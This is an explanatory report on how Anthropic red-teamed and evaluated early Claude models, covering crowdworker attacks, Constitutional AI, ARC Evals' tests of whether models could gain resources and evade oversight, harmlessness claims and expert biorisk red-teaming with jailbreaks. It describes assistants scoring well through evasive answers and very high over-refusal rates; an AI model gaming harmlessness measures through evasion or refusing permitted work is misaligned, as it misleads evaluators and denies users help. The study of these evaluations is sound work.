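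Anthropic researchers used the numbers inside a model as it processed a prompt to measure how unusual the prompt looked compared with ordinary requests for help. In the 52-billion-parameter model, a harmful prompt looked more unusual than an ordinary one about 85% of the time, and smaller models did worse. But after the researchers added ten examples of harmful prompts, a model with only 13 million parameters reached 86%.

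A further problem was that the assistants could reach high scores more easily for harmlessness than for helpfulness. In one 52-billion-parameter training run, the assistant's harmlessness score rose to the top of the range found in the red-teaming data, while its helpfulness score stayed in the ordinary range for helpfulness data. Preference models are least reliable at high scores, where they have few training examples, so the assistant's best harmlessness results warrant the most caution.

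### Evasive answers

Ganguli and colleagues believed that the rejection-sampling models were hard to attack partly because they evaded questions. They based this on reading the conversations and didn't count how many replies were evasive, so it is unknown how much of the models' advantage would remain without those replies.

Evasion distorts the comparison because evasive answers score well on every measure in the experiment. A worker trying to get an insult fails whether the model explains why it won't insult anyone or just says it can't answer. If the evasive model also says it can't answer an innocent question about religion, its scores are unaffected, because the workers weren't asking innocent questions.

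Rejection sampling could make evasion much more common than it is in the underlying model. Suppose, for illustration, that the prompted model evades a hostile question 10% of the time, that its 16 replies are independent, and that the preference model ranks evasive replies highest. The worker, who is shown the top two replies, would then see at least one evasive reply about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9^16) and two about 49% of the time. Rejection sampling might also explain why model size made so little difference, since even a poor model will usually write something harmless in 16 attempts.

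Later in 2022, Anthropic changed the instructions for its comparison tests. For *Constitutional AI*, the researchers told workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The harmlessness gap between the helpfulness-only model and the model trained on both kinds of data was much smaller than in the earlier paper. The researchers think the new instruction raised the helpfulness-only model's score and lowered the other's. They had also switched to workers from a different company, Surge AI, and improved the underlying language models, so the effect of the instruction can't be isolated. Still, a large part of the apparent harmlessness in the earlier results may have been evasiveness.

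### Predicting the workers' ratings

*Constitutional AI* also describes a harmfulness score that doesn't depend on comparing two models. The researchers trained a language model to read the full text of a red-teaming conversation and predict how successful the worker had rated the attack, from 0 to 4. Training penalised the square of the error, which pushes a model towards predicting the average rating that similar conversations received. Workers' ratings cluster at the two ends of the scale, so a prediction of 2 may mean that half of workers would call the attack a complete failure and half a complete success, rather than that the reply was moderately harmful.

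The researchers hand-picked 64 red-teaming prompts that they had kept out of training. At different points in training, each 52-billion-parameter assistant answered every prompt 256 times, and the researchers averaged the predicted harmfulness scores. The helpfulness-only model became more harmful as training went on. The model trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harmlessness became less harmful, as did two models that learned harmlessness from an AI's judgements.

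Using the same prompts for every model removes chance differences caused by which worker tested which model. Answering each prompt 256 times also cuts the random error for that prompt by a factor of 16, the square root of 256. But there are only 64 prompts, all hand-picked, and they can't adapt to a model's answers. That last weakness apparently made the 14-conversation prompt look so effective in earlier tests. The researchers warn that the scores may be poorly calibrated because workers use the scale differently.

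Late in training, the model given human feedback on both helpfulness and harmlessness got worse Elo scores for harmlessness, which were based on workers' comparisons between models. Yet the predictor's scores showed it becoming less harmful. The researchers suspect that it was becoming more evasive. The workers making comparisons had been told to mark down evasive answers, whereas the predictor was trained on ratings from people who recorded only whether an attack worked. By both measures, the helpfulness-only model became more harmful with training, probably because it grew more willing to help with dangerous tasks.

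### Other explanations for the 2022 results

Three model sizes are very few for finding a trend. If size had no effect and each model's result depended on quirks of its own training, harm would still fall with each increase in size one time in six. With four types of model, at least one would show this pattern about half the time. This calculation ignores how large the differences are, and Ganguli and colleagues call the differences for RLHF significant. But collecting more attacks on the same three models wouldn't rule out a quirk in one of them.

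Some workers were also much better attackers than others. Ganguli and colleagues accounted for this with a regression that controlled for each worker's general ability, the harmfulness of the stated plan and the platform the worker came from, and their main results held.

The regression didn't control for when an attack took place. The preference model behind rejection sampling and RLHF learned from attacks on the prompted model, so workers must have made many of those attacks before the rejection sampling and RLHF models existed, and some had a lot of practice by then. Bai and colleagues thought that the quality of their workers had probably improved over the project, but also that people who had done the task many times might drift towards more esoteric conversations. Practice could have made the later models look either weaker or stronger than they were.

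Workers' effort is harder to correct for, because payment by the set gave most of them a reason to move on when a model refused. If they did, a model that refuses at first but complies later would look safer than it is. The regression also can't account for attacks that nobody tried. The role-play attacks that worked for Anthropic's own staff are missing from the data, so the RLHF model's good record is at least partly due to workers not thinking of them.

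The advantage of rejection sampling is the most reliable finding because it appears on both measures and at all three model sizes. The main reservation is that these models tended to avoid harm by giving evasive answers.

### From research models to current systems

Later research supports part of the 2022 pattern. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) point out that a clear trend is hard to identify from three model sizes. They tested many more, using automated attacks on two families of openly available models. Without safety training, larger models were often harder to attack, but not reliably so. On one task, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to fool. Among chat models with safety training, resistance rose steadily with size, up to 14 billion parameters. The researchers think this is because larger models learn more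 from each example in safety training. That would fit the 2022 results, in which only the RLHF models seemed to become harder to attack as size increased.

Larger models also take more computing to protect. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed public data on models that sort text into categories, and estimated that the computing needed to push attackers' success below 10% grows as model size to the power 0.60. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much. The computing needed to train a model grows faster than this, which is mildly encouraging, but a text classifier is very different from an assistant that can write anything.

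Tests of complete chat models give conflicting results on whether harm rises or falls with size. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that unsafe replies in Google's Gemma 3 family rose from 6.2% at 1 billion parameters to 14.5% at 27 billion, often because the larger model opened with a disclaimer and then complied. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) reports that Gemma models got safer with size and that four other families got worse. Its Gemma trend appears to be based on two models, and the two studies used different attacks, so both results could be correct for what was measured. *aiXamine* (2026) found that safety generally improved with size in three families, but improved little beyond about 4 billion parameters.

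Comparisons between companies' models are even harder to interpret. In *Unpredictable Safety* (2026), the largest of the five models was the safest and the smallest was the least safe, but the models also differed in their data and safety training, and the study does not attribute the difference to size. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 46 models, so it could better separate these factors, and it found fewer violations in larger models. But Llama models with 70 billion parameters still had high violation rates, and the test covered only one narrow use.

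The effect of model size can also reverse from one generation of a developer's models to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Google's Gemini models. The larger Pro model was more sycophantic than the smaller Flash model in Gemini 2.5, but slightly less so in Gemini 3.0. Sycophancy is a different fault from helping with a robbery, but the reversal shows why a trend among three research models from 2022 can't predict how a current system will behave. Its developer would have to test that system, and compare it with smaller models that had the same training to learn how size affects its behavior.

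## Safety testing of the first Claude models

Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023 and published almost nothing about how it had tested the model for safety. In the announcement, Anthropic made one comparative safety claim, that Claude is "much less likely to produce harmful outputs", and attributed it to early customers. It didn't say what they were comparing Claude with or whether anyone had measured the difference.

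A TechCrunch report excerpted in beSpacific's *Anthropic launches Claude, a chatbot to rival OpenAI’s ChatGPT* describes a closed beta in late 2022, followed by quiet testing with launch partners that included Notion, Quora, the search engine DuckDuckGo and the legal software company Robin AI. Anthropic called this a chance to test its systems carefully "in the wild". In the announcement, the partners praise Claude's conversation, tutoring and contract drafting. A trial like this may well reveal that a model is rude to students or invents contract terms, but it is a poor way to learn what a determined attacker could get from the model, because partners building products on it have little reason to attack it.

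Anthropic almost certainly did more safety testing than its March 2023 announcement describes. It had been paying crowdworkers to attack its models since 2021, and in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (October 2023) the company said it still relied mainly on crowdworkers' side-by-side comparisons of two models. But the March announcement gives no red-teaming results or test scores. It doesn't include how often Claude went along with harmful requests, or what result would have made Anthropic delay the release. The company launched Claude Instant, a lighter and cheaper model, the same day and gave no separate safety information about it.

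### Constitutional AI, from red-teaming to training

Anthropic had published far more about how it trained its assistants to be harmless. Its method, Constitutional AI, uses the crowdworkers' attacks as training material, and Anthropic later confirmed using it on Claude. The researchers wanted an assistant that declines bad requests and explains why, because their earlier assistants had learned to avoid answering, which scored well. They also wanted to train it without asking people to label harmful replies.

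The process begins with red-team prompts. Each prompt is part of a conversation, ending with a hostile message from the user, so one conversation can supply several. The researchers had 42,496 prompts written by people, nearly all of them crowdworkers from the earlier red-teaming work. They showed some examples to a language model, which wrote 140,335 more, or about 77% of the final 182,831.

An assistant trained only to be helpful then answers each prompt, often harmfully. The researchers instruct it to critique its own answer according to a written principle, for example by looking for anything unethical, racist or illegal. They then instruct it to rewrite the answer to remove the problem.

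*Constitutional AI* includes an example in which someone asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The assistant first offered tips, then revised its answer to advise against theft and suggest food banks. In its next critique, it called the revised answer perfect. Two rounds later, although no one had mentioned children, it wrote that the talk of illegality might be too intense for young children.

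The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on every prompt, for a total of about 731,000 revisions. For each round they drew one of 16 principles at random. Using more principles didn't improve the revisions' harmlessness scores, but the researchers thought it made the revisions more varied.

The first revision usually removed most of the harm. With later revisions, helpfulness scores fell and harmlessness scores kept rising, though preference scores are least reliable at the high end. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and in large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. This reason isn't very convincing if the critiques are often wrong, because readers would get a mistaken idea of why the answer changed.

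Next, the researchers trained a new language model to imitate the revised answers. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers to 135,296 prompts from crowdworkers so that the model wouldn't learn only to object. The resulting model was less harmful than the helpful-only assistant but more harmful than one trained with human feedback on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

#### Preference labels from a model

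The second stage works like RLHF, except that a language model takes over the crowdworker's job of judging harm. The newly trained assistant writes two replies to each of the 182,831 prompts. A separate model, the feedback model, receives the conversation, a principle and the two replies as options A and B. One principle asks which reply a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers read off the probability that the feedback model gives to each option and rescale the two so that they add up to 1:

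label for A = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If the feedback model gives A a probability of 0.45 and B a probability of 0.15, the label for A is 0.75. The preference model then learns to score A about 1.1 points above B, which corresponds to a 75% chance that A wins. Training on these probabilities worked much better than labeling A as the outright winner.

The researchers also tried having the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. This improved its judgement, but it had usually settled on an answer by the end of its reasoning, so the probabilities came out close to 0 or 1. Assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore clamped these labels to between 40% and 60%. The target gap between the scores of two replies is only 0.4 points for a 60% label, compared with 4.6 for a 99% label.

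Anthropic trained the preference model on the 182,831 machine-generated harmlessness labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as before, with another 491,142 machine-written red-team prompts. People had written about 6% of the red-team prompts in use by this point.

#### How well it worked

Crowdworkers compared 24 versions of the assistants, making 8,135 judgements of harmlessness and 10,274 of helpfulness. At any given level of helpfulness, the assistants trained with AI feedback were less harmful than those trained with human feedback. The researchers also found that the AI-feedback assistants were almost never evasive. When trained too much, though, they became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to most replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

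The method depends on the feedback model judging replies reasonably well. Anthropic's researchers tested this on 438 pairs of replies they had written or ranked, about half of them new and deliberately difficult. Large language models that reasoned before choosing were nearly as accurate as preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

This is good evidence that the method improved Anthropic's research models. It is much weaker evidence that the Claude customers used was safe, because nobody tested that model in these experiments. The machine-written prompts probably share some of the gaps in the human-written prompts they imitated, such as the shortage of role-play attacks. The researchers also warned that a method that needs less human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people have not thoroughly tested or observed. Collecting that feedback is slow and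 unpleasant, but it means people spend a lot of time looking at what a model does.

They also chose the 16 principles for research, in what they called an ad hoc way. By June 2023 Anthropic had published the constitution for a later version, Claude 1.3. It promised to do the same for its other public models in its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), a submission to the US government. Outsiders could then see the company's aims, but they still needed test results to know how close it had come to meeting them.

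### The ARC Evals assessment

ARC Evals, a small outside team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that later became METR, had tested Claude for something quite different. On 17 March 2023, three days after Claude's release, it published an update on its work with Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4, according to METR. Some of the testing must therefore have taken place around or before the launch, but Anthropic didn't mention it in the announcement.

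The team wanted to know whether a model could gain resources and evade human oversight by itself, not whether it would try to. Beth Barnes, who ran the project, reported that the models could not carry out the dangerous activities the team tried to assess, although they managed several of the necessary components. Barnes expected this result and called the testing "insufficient for many reasons".

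One of those reasons was probably elicitation. On its website in 2023, ARC Evals said its researchers made simple adjustments to their prompts when a model got stuck, but had not yet fine-tuned models, or given them extra training, to fix particular weaknesses. A little training can make a model reliably use a skill that it otherwise shows only occasionally. The team also said it had not yet completed what it would consider an authoritative evaluation of any model.

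Anthropic gave its own account in October. It had expected the collaboration to be straightforward, but ARC needed so much scientific and engineering help that Anthropic had to take staff away from its internal evaluations. ARC had also withheld some details of its methods, as auditors usually do to protect a test. When Anthropic saw the final report, it realised it could have helped ARC find more concerning behaviour if it had known those details.

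That admission is fairly important because it means the assessment may have underestimated Claude. It also points to a difficulty with outside audits, since the people who know best how to get the most out of a model tend to work for the company that built it, which has an interest in a reassuring result. Auditors may miss things without the company's help, but relying on it makes them less independent. In its June submission, Anthropic called ARC's work early-stage but still asked for mandatory external red-teaming before developers release advanced models.

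Researchers at Stanford University also included Anthropic's models in HELM, a standard set of tests for comparing language models. Anthropic had trained Claude to work with conversations in a particular format, but HELM prompted every company's model in the same way. Anthropic said that HELM therefore gave a misleading impression of Claude. HELM could also take months to cover a new model, by which time its developer might have replaced it.

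### What "twice as good" can mean

When Anthropic launched Claude 2 on 11 July 2023, it reported that the model was "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3 on an internal red-teaming evaluation. The evaluation was an automated test on "a large representative set of harmful prompts", and staff regularly checked the results by hand.

The announcement includes neither the prompts nor their number, and it doesn't give either model's score. Read literally, the claim is that Claude 2 gave harmless responses twice as often. That is possible only if Claude 1.3 gave them at most half the time, which would be an alarming thing to announce. Anthropic more likely meant that harmful responses fell by half. Even then, the practical meaning depends on how common they were to begin with, as these invented figures show:

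| Harmful replies from Claude 1.3 | Harmful replies from Claude 2 | Harmful replies avoided per 1,000 harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 200 |
| 2% | 1% | 10 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 1 |

In the top row, Claude 2 is a great improvement but still unsafe. In the bottom row, both models do very well on this set of prompts, and a handful of replies could account for the difference between them.

An outside test from the following month gives some idea of a possible base rate. For *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), three annotators judged six chatbots' replies to 939 risky prompts. Claude gave 16 harmful replies, or 1.7%, compared with 14 for ChatGPT, 23 for GPT-4 and 3 for Meta's LLaMA-2. Halving Claude's figure would leave 8. If two equally safe models answered separate sets of prompts and gave 24 harmful replies in total, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 8 would occur by chance about 15% of the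 time. Anthropic presumably ran both models on the same prompts, which makes the comparison more precise. Its prompts may also have been harder, which would mean a higher base rate and a more reliable ratio.

Whether "twice as good" is meaningful also depends on how the automated test scored replies. A ratio makes sense if the test counted harmful replies, but not if it averaged a preference model's scores, because only the differences between those scores have meaning. Using a preference model would also raise the circularity problem again if Anthropic had trained Claude 2 to score well with a similar one.

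A model that refused to answer would also score well here, just as evasive answers did in the 2022 experiment. Anthropic knew from experience that such scores could be misleading. When it ran a standard test of social bias on its models, some scored 0, which means no bias. The staff were pleased until a colleague who had helped design the test asked whether the models were answering the questions at all. They were not, and Anthropic wrote that the results were "technically unbiased" but completely useless.

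Something similar may have inflated the Claude 2 figure, though the evidence is indirect. *OR-Bench* (2024) measures how often chatbots refuse prompts that sound harmful but are safe. Claude 2.1, the next release, refused 99.8% of them in one set of results, compared with 43.8% for the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9.7% for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. The Claude models also refused most of the truly toxic prompts, so a test of harmlessness alone would have ranked them among the safest. Claude 2.1 used the same base model as Claude 2, but Anthropic had made it more likely to admit uncertainty on factual questions, so its refusal rate may not be a good estimate of Claude 2's.

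Claude 2 probably did better than Claude 1.3 on Anthropic's prompts, but the announcement doesn't include enough information to work out by how much.

Anthropic said in the announcement that no model is immune to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. It had pointed out in its June submission that red-teamers can miss a weakness.

### What Anthropic disclosed about each model

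The Claude 2 announcement is much more precise about ability than about safety. According to Anthropic, Claude 2 scored 76.5% on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, up from 73.0% for Claude 1.3. Scores also rose from 56.0% to 71.2% on a Python coding test and from 85.2% to 88.0% on school mathematics problems. The announcement names each of these tests and gives both models' scores, but it does not do so for its harmlessness claim.

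Still, this was a clear improvement on the first Claude's release in March. Claude 2 also had a model card, which describes a model's intended purpose, limitations, training data and performance. The launch announcement for the first Claude lists intended uses but doesn't report measured performance, describe the training data or discuss limitations. Anthropic had promised in June to publish model cards with all future releases, and its *Model reporting and information sharing* later cited the Claude 2 card as an example of the company's approach.

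Outside researchers graded the company's disclosure before and after the card appeared. *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) used public information to score ten companies and organisations from 0 to 4 on each of 12 requirements in the European Parliament's draft of the law. Anthropic got 7 points out of 48, according to Axios' *Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds* (2023). Only the German company Aleph Alpha, with 5, did worse among the scores Axios listed, and the open model BLOOM came top with 36. Many of the requirements concern matters such as copyright and energy use, so a low score doesn't mean Claude was dangerous. But evaluation and risk mitigation were among the weakest areas across the industry, and none of the ten explained which risks they had failed to mitigate and why.

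That October, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) graded Claude 2 on a different set of criteria:

| Area of disclosure | Claude 2 | Average of ten developers |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 80% | 62% |
| Training methods | 75% | 48% |
| Mitigations | 40% | 26% |
| Risks | 29% | 24% |
| Training data | 0% | 20% |
| Computing | 0% | 17% |

The two assessments used different criteria, so they can't show how much Anthropic improved between June and October. The October grades show that, even with a model card, Anthropic disclosed much more about what Claude 2 could do than about its risks, although it was slightly above average on both.

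Anthropic's next addition, the *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix*, deals mostly with honesty. It describes a test of 150 factual questions that scored wrong answers differently from admissions of not knowing, and reports 30% fewer incorrect answers about long documents. It has no new red-teaming figure that would help readers interpret the one from July.

Anthropic's safety reporting has since grown a great deal. In 2026, it published a full system card for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a separate summary of the model's main safety evaluations. But more reporting hasn't always brought higher transparency scores. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Anthropic five points fewer than the year before, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI also lost points.

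## Expert evaluations of biological risk made public in July 2023

In July 2023, the month it launched Claude 2, Anthropic disclosed that biosecurity specialists had been testing its models for knowledge of biological weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the project to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July. The next day, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) gave a slightly fuller account. Both accounts were general, and Amodei told the senators that his was "at a very coarse level of detail".

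### How the specialists worked

Over six months, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with the experts as they tried to get harmful biological information from its model. They began by writing threat models, descriptions of how someone might cause harm. Each specified what information would be dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the answers would have to be. An attacker usually needs many correct pieces of information, so one alarming reply is weak evidence of danger, whereas one nasty reply could make an attack successful in the crowdworker study.

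The expert project was small compared with the crowdworker project, whose 38,961 published attacks would have taken about 3,900 hours at ten conversations an hour. But the specialists spent all their time on one subject, including some time learning how to question a language model. Anthropic recommends at least 100 hours of close work for any project of this kind.

The experts used the model over a secure connection, without the monitoring and enforcement tools applied to the public version. They also had to learn to jailbreak it, which suggests that it still had at least some of its harmlessness training. If so, any refusal they couldn't get around would have hidden some of the model's knowledge.

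Anthropic didn't name its experts. In November, Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) identified the contractor as Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity research company. Gryphon's executive chair described the work in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD* (2023), for a Senate forum in December. The statement is more informative about the method than anything Anthropic published in July.

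According to Casagrande, Gryphon's staff had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. They wrote several dozen questions about the knowledge gaps that would hold back someone trying to make a weapon. They asked every question at least ten times because a model's answers vary.

### What they found

Anthropic reported that then-current models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed and useful information at an expert level. This was infrequent in most of the areas it studied, but not all. It also saw "indications" that larger models were more capable, and expected access to tools to make models more capable still.

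Casagrande's account is similar. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time, and they answered a few critical questions correctly nearly every time. One team member judged that the models helped with problems in that person's own research field at the level of a postdoctoral researcher.

"At least some of the time" is a low bar when the testers ask ten times. The figures below are invented and assume that each answer is independent of the others:

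| Chance that a single answer is right | At least one right answer in ten attempts at one question | Right first time on five different questions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 3% |
| 90% | Over 99.9% | 59% |

A model that is right only one time in five would get most questions right at least once in ten attempts. A specialist can pick out the correct answer, but a novice may not be able to. Reliability matters much more than the model's best answer to someone who needs several correct answers in a row, so the questions that models answered correctly nearly every time are the more worrying part of the result.

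Gryphon also worked with developers to test versions that reproduced how models had performed several months or a year earlier. It asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and the older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought a study a year earlier would probably have found little risk, and that models able to give real help might exist within another year.

Software almost certainly did most of the scoring in that comparison, since a person marking one answer a minute would need 167 hours to mark 10,000. Anthropic says one of the project's aims was to turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests. Neither account reports how often the automatic scores agreed with a specialist's. Casagrande was also describing work for several developers, so the improvement may not be specific to Claude. The improvement was from older versions to newer ones, whereas Anthropic's claim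 was about model size, and a newer model may do better because of its training rather than its size.

Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than they could with only the internet, and do things they otherwise couldn't. It thought both effects were probably small in 2023 but growing fairly fast.

The company also reported that two safeguards helped. Changes to training, including Constitutional AI, reduced harmful answers by making the model better at distinguishing harmful uses of biology from harmless ones. Filters that classify text as dangerous or safe made it harder for an attacker to collect the necessary chain of expert-level answers. Anthropic had put both in place on its public model by the time of the post.

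Anthropic gave no figures for either safeguard, so "meaningfully" fewer harmful answers could mean a tenth fewer or almost no harmful answers at all. It also didn't report how many legitimate questions the safeguards blocked. That number could be large, since Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that the abilities people could misuse are the same ones that make AI promising for scientists. The filters run on Anthropic's own service, so they would not stop a thief who had copied the model.

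### What an expert's judgement can show

Specialists, unlike the crowdworkers, can tell a correct technical answer from plausible nonsense. They can also notice when an answer leaves out the difficult part or is correct but useless in practice. This makes the project's main finding, that models sometimes gave expert-level answers, fairly credible even without the transcripts.

The test is also unrealistic in that a specialist knows what to ask, recognises a wrong answer and can rephrase the question until the model gives a better answer. A person without training may do none of this, so an expert's success with a model is weak evidence of how a beginner would do. The test can also underestimate the risk, because testers with limited time and little experience of language models may miss things that a patient attacker would find.

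The project did not measure a comparison group. To find out how much a model helps, researchers would give the same task to two similar groups, one with the model and one with only the internet. Graders would then mark the results without knowing which group produced them. The difference between the groups' results is called uplift. Without this comparison, an expert who reads a model's answer can only estimate what a search engine would have turned up.

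Casagrande acknowledged that the red-teaming could not establish whether a model's knowledge was enough to act on, or whether the model was a better source of it than a search engine or a library. Anthropic came close to saying the same. It still wanted to measure how much models speed up harmful work compared with a search engine, and thought this experiment very important. Its claim that a model could accelerate an attacker "relative to solely having internet access" was therefore an informed opinion about something it had not yet measured. OpenAI made comparison with existing resources a design principle of its 2024 study, and several later trials used control groups.

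Amodei went further than the post on one point, telling the Senate that some of the necessary knowledge "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks" and that models could supply part of it. Models learn from text, much of it public, so the information may have been scattered through research papers that an ordinary search wouldn't bring together, or the model may have worked it out from related material. Or nobody may have searched hard enough. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic says whether anyone spent a comparable number of hours looking for the same answers online.

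Anthropic didn't say in 2023 how many experts took part or whether they all agreed. Biodefence experts who later tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the company reached mixed conclusions.

### The forecast to the Senate

*Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023) divides the risks of AI into short-term, medium-term and long-term, and places the misuse of biology in the medium term, two to three years away. Models in 2023 could fill in some of the difficult steps towards a weapon, "incompletely and unreliably". A "straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that, unless developers and governments put suitable safeguards in place, models would fill in all the missing steps within that time, giving many more people the technical ability to carry out a large attack.

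The testimony explains why Amodei expected rapid progress in general. The number of chips used to train a model was growing by a factor of two to five each year. Chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of training methods was roughly doubling every year. Amodei treats the product of the three as a rough measure of a system's power:

slowest yearly growth = 2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 5.7

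fastest yearly growth = 5 × 2 × 2 = 20

The product would grow about 32-fold in two years at the slowest rate and 8,000-fold in three years at the fastest. This very wide range describes only what goes into a model. Estimating a date for biological weapons would also require knowing how biological skill rises with training, and the testimony includes no data on that. Anthropic had argued in its 2022 paper on predictability that particular abilities are hard to forecast. Gryphon's test of older versions is the nearest thing to a measured trend, and it reached back only about a year.

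The evidence supported the direction of the forecast far better than its date. However, Amodei presented it as a substantial risk rather than a certainty, and a policymaker who waited for a precise date might well have acted too late.

The transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) shows that Amodei left the condition about safeguards out of the spoken version of the forecast. Later in the hearing, he called the biological risks "likely to come in 2 to 3 years". The subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, said that several witnesses had put the most severe biological dangers two years away, and that it might be less. Asked what Congress should do, Amodei told senators to "target 2025, 2026", with some chance of 2024.

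The Daily Beast reported that David Sacks, who became Donald Trump's adviser on AI, later complained on a podcast that Amodei had said AI would create bioweapons and that this never came true. Amodei's written forecast was instead about what models would be able to do without safeguards, and the absence of an attack doesn't show whether it was right.

Anthropic's later decisions are a better test of the July 2023 testimony. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that Anthropic activated stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4, less than two years after the testimony. It had designed these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make bioweapons, but it called the step "precautionary and provisional". *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether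 models refuse dangerous biological requests, reports that Anthropic applied equivalent protections to Claude Opus 4.8. The evidence suggested that this model could plausibly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon, though it did not reach the company's threshold for helping experts develop new ones.

By Anthropic's own assessments, the timing of its forecast was about right. However, "could plausibly help" is a weaker finding than "fill in all the missing pieces", and Anthropic made both the forecast and the assessments. The industry was still concerned in June 2026, when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly warned Congress that AI was making bioweapons too easy to design and create, according to Quiroz (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*.

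### What stayed private

In 2022 Anthropic had published tens of thousands of hostile conversations for anyone to download. It didn't publish a single exchange from the biology project. Its July disclosures also left out:

- the questions, the prompts and the jailbreaks that worked
- the number of experts and their names
- the scoring method, including what counted as "expert level"
- which areas of biology gave frequent expert-level answers, and how frequent they were
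- results for each model or each size of model
- any measurement of how far the safeguards reduced harmful answers
- how the experts arrived at the comparison with the internet

The post refers to "our model" and to "frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones, without naming the model tested. Blumenthal spoke at the hearing as though the work had been about Claude 2, and at least one policy paper cited it that way. But the six months of work began around January and Claude 2 came out on 11 July, so much of the testing probably involved earlier models or unfinished versions.

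Anthropic shared more in private, briefing American officials and researchers at private institutes. Amodei said they all found the results "disquieting", and he offered a briefing to any senator who wanted one. The company was also trying out a process for telling other developers about risks and safeguards, which Amodei told the Senate was meant more to alert other companies than to inform the public. When Semafor asked about the findings in November, Anthropic declined to comment further.

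### The dispute over secrecy

*Propaganda or Science* (2023), by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, was the most detailed early criticism. It follows up the biological citations in a Centre for the Governance of AI paper, which argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly. 1a3orn thought Anthropic's statements were the paper's best evidence, but they rested on data nobody outside the company could see and on the company's own interpretation of it.

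1a3orn applies two tests to claims of this kind. The first is whether the model provides something people can't easily get elsewhere. The second is whether a lack of information is what stops people from making these weapons, since information that removes a thousandth of the difficulty adds very little danger. The July disclosures included an answer to the first, but no supporting data, and little on the second. 1a3orn also asks what a "small" effect means, and whether the comparison would look the same for an attacker who also had textbooks and academic journals.

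The essay accepts that Anthropic's statements are "more than zero evidence" but considers them a poor basis for law. It also notes that the policy paper cited both Anthropic's post and a newspaper article about Amodei's testimony. These look like two sources, but both came from the same unpublished project. In its 2024 study, OpenAI likewise could cite only "statements from Anthropic" for similar findings.

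Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, reviewed the ways people might misuse openly released models, including for bioweapons, and found too little research to establish the marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with existing technology such as web search. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, criticised research on AI and biorisk for immature methods and limited transparency. Three of the four red-teaming studies they compared involved Gryphon, so the findings were less independent than they appeared. Later assessments have superseded their view that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk, but their criticism of transparency doesn't depend on that view.

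Some of these critics also had interests of their own. Several of Peppin's colleagues worked for Cohere and Mistral, AI companies that had reason to dislike rules based on biological risk. Anthropic's interests are less clear. It sold access to closed models and warned about the danger of open ones, so restrictions on open release could have helped its business. But it was also admitting to a danger in its own product, and Amodei told the Senate that the risks from the open models released so far were relatively limited.

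A separate objection is that the tests examined the wrong obstacle. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, told Semafor that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire in a laboratory and can't easily put into words. In her view, a model can't replace it. The July findings couldn't settle whether she was right, because grading written answers doesn't show whether a reader could carry out the work. But Amodei's claim was about missing knowledge, and a model that supplied it would still remove one of several barriers.

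Publishing a list of the questions that matter, with the answers a model got right, would come close to publishing a guide for making a weapon, and publishing the jailbreaks would show readers how to get the remaining answers. Redacting individual answers might not be enough, because attackers could use the scores for each topic to see where a model is worth consulting. Anthropic called the details "highly sensitive" for reasons like these. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who testified beside Amodei, told the subcommittee that governments should classify some research on countering dangerous AI and share it only with trusted parties.

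This is a good reason to withhold the questions and answers, but a much weaker one to withhold the number of experts, the overall scores for models of different sizes, or the effect of the safeguards. In a December statement, Casagrande disclosed roughly how many questions Gryphon had asked, how often it repeated them and how older models compared, without including any of the models' answers. Anthropic could presumably have released much the same information in July.

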